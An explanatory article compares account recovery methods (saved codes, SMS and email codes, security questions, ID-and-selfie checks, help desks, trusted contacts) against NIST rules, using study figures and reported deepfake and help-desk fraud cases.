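Voice cloning may help an attacker get such a code, depending on where Alice keeps it, though it doesn't help anyone guess it. If she leaves the code in her brother's safe, a caller using a clone of her voice can ask him for it. He is then effectively a trustee, and the attacker has to fool only him. He also hasn't had the instructions that Apple gives its recovery contacts.

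*Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021), a guide for people who design login systems, lists the ways saved codes fail honest owners. Some owners never copy the code, store it carelessly or lose it. Others keep it in the same password manager as the password, so they lose both together. The guide includes no figures for how often these failures happen. On Reddit, according to the guide, a user who has lost the password, the backup codes and every device for the second login step cannot recover the account.

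### Codes sent by text or email

When recovery codes are sent by text message, an impostor may have to fool a phone company employee. If the employee moves Alice's number to a new SIM card, the impostor receives her codes. A clone of her voice adds little, since the employee has never heard her.

NIST allows a recovery code sent by text or phone call to work for at most 10 minutes, and one sent by email for at most 24 hours. It permits codes sent over the phone network for recovery even though, for ordinary logins, they are the only method it classes as "restricted". A service that uses a restricted method must warn users of the risk, offer them an alternative and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable.

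A service can also send the code by post, and the code may then stay valid for 21 days within the contiguous United States or 30 days elsewhere. This is slow, but an attacker abroad would find it much harder to intercept a letter than to take over an inbox.

Text messages and email work fairly well for legitimate owners. Markert and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Google accounts in which 81% of recovery attempts by text message succeeded, compared with 75% by email and 61% by security questions. Intruders may have made some of the failed attempts, so the success rates for legitimate owners could be higher.

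### Four methods tested on the same people's terms

The pre-study by Markert and colleagues tested email, text messages, security questions and trustees in the same way. Students created accounts on a website and solved puzzles about rotated shapes, which they believed the study was about. The website assigned the four recovery methods in turn, so each group had 18 or 19 people. A week later the students came back for more puzzles, and three weeks after that the website rejected their passwords, even if correct, and made them recover their accounts. Of the 74 who started, 44 finished.

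| Method | Gave up during set-up | Completed the reset | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0 | All | 34 seconds |
| Text message | 1 | 11 of 12 | 98 seconds |
| Security questions | 4 | 11 of 12 | 16 minutes |
| Trustees | 7 | 9 of 12 | About 7 hours |

Trustees did worst on every measure. Security questions matched text messages on completed resets but took longer and put off more people at the start. The average time for security questions is misleadingly high because two participants were slow, one taking more than two and a half hours. The trustee average understates how long recovery takes with real friends, because some participants had entered three addresses of their own. They needed about three hours, while those who had named real friends needed around 14.

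The groups were too small to compare success rates reliably, since trustees would have matched text messages with two more resets. The seven people who gave up during set-up are better evidence of a problem. They left when the website asked for their friends' email addresses, before their friends had to do anything.

Four weeks is also a short test of memory. In the Google research, half of the users needed a reset within about 11 months, and people forget more answers in that time than in four weeks. In the 18-month follow-up by Lassak and colleagues, both security questions and trustees lagged behind email and text messages.

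Participants in both studies couldn't log in but had lost nothing else. Email works very well for someone who can open their inbox. Someone who had lost their phone and laptop in a fire would have had more trouble using a text message or an email, and might have found a friend's help useful even if it took 14 hours.

### Questions put by a service

A service has to choose security questions that millions of people can answer, which makes the answers easy to guess. Saxe cites a survey in which half of Americans named blue or green as their favourite colour. Answers leaked from companies remain useful in later attacks, because nobody can change their mother's maiden name.

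Saxe's own experience shows how little the questions can protect. The family held shares through an online portal, and Saxe could never remember the password when the tax forms were due. The recovery page asked for Saxe's wife's date of birth and her mother's maiden name. Saxe answered both every year and collected the forms. The portal didn't require a new password or tell the account holder that anyone had used recovery.

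Honest owners can fail recovery questions because they forget which answer they gave or spell it differently. Someone who answers everything perfectly may even be more suspicious than someone who makes mistakes, since a fraudster can read the answers from a file. Saxe advises services not to use questions about personal records for recovery at all.

### An identity document and a selfie

In this method, Alice photographs her passport and then her face, and software checks whether the two faces match. It may ask her to turn her head or smile to show that a live person is in front of the camera. An attacker can hold a fake up to the camera or use a virtual camera, a program that sends fake video to the service as if it came from a real camera. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, names high-security account recovery as a case where this check can be the only barrier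 against identity theft.

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a man who had beaten such checks at ABN AMRO, a large bank, to open 47 accounts in other people's names, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that he blended his own face with the one on a victim's document and submitted the result as a selfie, or altered the photo on the document to resemble him. He got some of the documents by posing online as a landlord and asking would-be tenants for a copy.

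The bank opened one account even though the passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man. Prosecutors said the bank's investigation began with that account, as Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reported.

A live video call is harder to beat, but people have tried. In August 2026 Spanish police arrested a man accused of making 38 attempts to get digital signature certificates in the names of more than 30 people. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), he held a forged identity card up to the webcam while software gave him the face on the card. Coloured bulbs imitated how a real card's security features catch the light. During one call, the face swap failed for a moment and his own face appeared. Police haven't said how many earlier attempts succeeded.

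The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 attempts to get past one lender's selfie checks with AI-generated images between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. The count shows that the attack is easy to try, but it doesn't measure how often it works. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and found that only five worked in real time, and three of those could feed a virtual camera. It relied on the tools' own documentation, gathered up to April 2025, so it is a weak guide to what attackers can do now.

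These cases involve new accounts and certificates, and a recovery check can be stricter. NIST allows a service to keep a picture from sign-up and compare it with the new selfie. A blend of the fraudster's face and Alice's would match her old picture less well, but a live swap that gives him her whole face might still pass. If the service only compares a new selfie with a new photo of a document, he can forge both.

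The best guide to how honest owners would do is the face-swap test in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, which rejected 11% of genuine sessions and accepted 3% of attacks. The figures exclude sessions that ran out of time, so real people may fail more often. Letting everyone try three times would help both Alice and the attacker. If the tries were independent, Alice would fail all three about once in 700 recoveries, while the attacker's chance of success would rise from 3% to 8%.

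Some owners have no identity document to show. A thief who took Alice's bag may have her passport as well as her phone. Others don't want to give a company their documents, and Saxe recalls the backlash when the US tax authority used the identity company ID.me in 2022. Most importantly, NIST allows recovery through an identity check only for accounts whose owner proved their identity earlier. If Alice opened an email account under a nickname, her passport doesn't show that the account is hers.

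### Support staff

Many companies outsource their help desks to contractors who have never met the employees they help. In August 2023 hackers posed as an IT user and persuaded an outsourced help desk to reset credentials at the casino company Caesars, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Attackers used similar tactics against two British retailers in 2025. They got an employee's password reset at the Co-op before breaking into its network, and also tricked help-desk workers to get into Marks & Spencer, according to The Independent's *M&S hackers tricked IT help desk workers to access company systems*. The security company Trusona reports that the chairman of Marks & Spencer described the attack to a parliamentary committee as "sophisticated impersonation" and said the point of entry involved a third party.

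There seems to be no public evidence that the callers in either year used AI, and they may not have needed it. The former intelligence analyst Jon DiMaggio listened to recordings of calls attributed to Scattered Spider, the group linked to these attacks. According to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the internet, he heard routine requests instead of the expert manipulation he had expected. A caller claimed to have forgotten a password, answered a few questions and got a new one. DeleteMe says the hard work was collecting the answers beforehand.

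A voice clone therefore adds as little here as it does at the phone company. AI helps attackers more with the research and could let one group call many help desks at once. After the 2025 attacks, Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to review how their help desks reset passwords, according to Doyle (2025), in *Attackers Tricked IT Help Desks at M&S and Co-op into Resetting Passwords*.

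A strict help desk will also turn away more honest callers, though none of these accounts includes a figure. Face-to-face checks are safer. Saxe's bank restores access to customers who visit a branch with a driving licence. Someone could forge the licence, but would have to turn up in person for every account. A company without branches can't offer this.

### Why NIST doesn't accept one contact alone

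NIST's approach to recovery contacts is close to Apple's and Microsoft's because the contact passes a code to the owner. The service may keep this code valid for 24 hours longer than one sent directly to the owner, so a texted code can last 24 hours and 10 minutes, and an emailed one 48 hours. The extra day is meant to give the contact time to pass the code on. It also gives Alice's brother time to call her back or visit her, which Google's 15-minute limit barely allows. The service must let owners see and change their contacts, and should remind them once a year to review the list.

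How much a contact's code is worth depends on the account. At NIST's first assurance level, which covers accounts protected by a password alone, one code from a contact is enough. At its second level, where logging in takes two different proofs, the owner must do one of the following:

- present two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as one from a contact and one saved on paper
- present one recovery code and use a login method that still works, such as a remembered password
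- repeat the identity proofing, if the account had it in the first place

So fooling Alice's brother is not enough to get into such an account, and fooling three trustees is not enough either, because their codes all come by the same method. If Google accepts a contact's confirmation alone for an account with two-step login, it is less strict than NIST.

Requiring any two of three recovery methods can protect an account better than relying on a contact alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Alice's three methods are a contact, an email address and a saved code. The contact is available 80% of the time, and she can open the inbox 75% of the time and find the code 60% of the time. An attacker has a 45% chance of fooling the contact, a 10% chance of controlling the inbox and a 1% chance of having the code. If these chances are independent, Alice gets back in 81% of the time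 and the attacker gets in 5% of the time. With the contact alone, the figures would be 80% and 45%. Even if the contact believes every caller, the attacker's chance under the two-method rule is only 11%.

Requiring two codes adds almost no protection if both depend on the same person, even though using two different methods satisfies NIST's rule. If Alice's brother is her recovery contact and also keeps her saved code in his safe, one convincing call to him can get both.

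NIST requires the service to send a notice after every recovery, to the owner or to someone the owner has designated. The service has to support at least two notification addresses and send the notice to all of them, usually excluding postal addresses. It also has to explain what to do if the owner didn't start the recovery. But NIST doesn't require the service to wait for an answer, so the notice may arrive too late to keep an intruder out, as in RSA's 2006 scheme.

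### Who is left without a good option

People with few close contacts have no good choice for how many trustees must approve a recovery. Suppose someone has two possible trustees, each available 80% of the time and each with a 45% chance of believing an impostor. If either can approve a recovery, the owner succeeds 96% of the time, but an impostor who tries both succeeds 70% of the time. If both must approve, the impostor's chance falls to 20% and the owner's to 64%. Technical rules can rule out even some of these contacts, since a friend without an Apple device can't be an Apple recovery contact. People with few contacts would be better off keeping a saved code in a bank's safe-deposit box, if they can afford one. A notary could also act as a trustee, for a fee.

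Almost every method in the table is weak against an abusive partner. The partner knows the answers to the security questions, which is one reason Saxe rejects such questions. They may also read the victim's texts, know where the printed code is, and have access to the passport and to years of video for a face swap. A partner who is the only recovery contact can take over the account without AI. Requiring several trustees helps if the others aren't the partner's relatives or friends.

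NIST's mandatory notice can make things worse here. If the victim recovers an account that the partner has taken over, the service must notify the addresses on file, and the partner may be reading one of them. An abuser could then learn that the victim is regaining control from the same notice that protects Alice from a stranger. Opening a new account that the partner doesn't know about may be safer than recovering the old one, but it doesn't bring back the photos or the money.

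Alice can lose her phone, laptop, passport and printed code all at once in a fire, a flood or a robbery abroad. Trustees are then the obvious fallback, but she has to remember how to reach them, and her call from a borrowed phone will sound just like the scam. In the example above, losing access to her inbox cuts her chance of recovery under NIST's rule from 81% to 48%, because she then needs both the contact and the saved code. If the code burned too, she has no chance unless she remembers her password or the service once checked her identity. If she has to rely on that identity check, she may need to replace her passport first. Keeping another copy of the code in a different building would prevent this, as long as the person keeping it isn't also her recovery contact.
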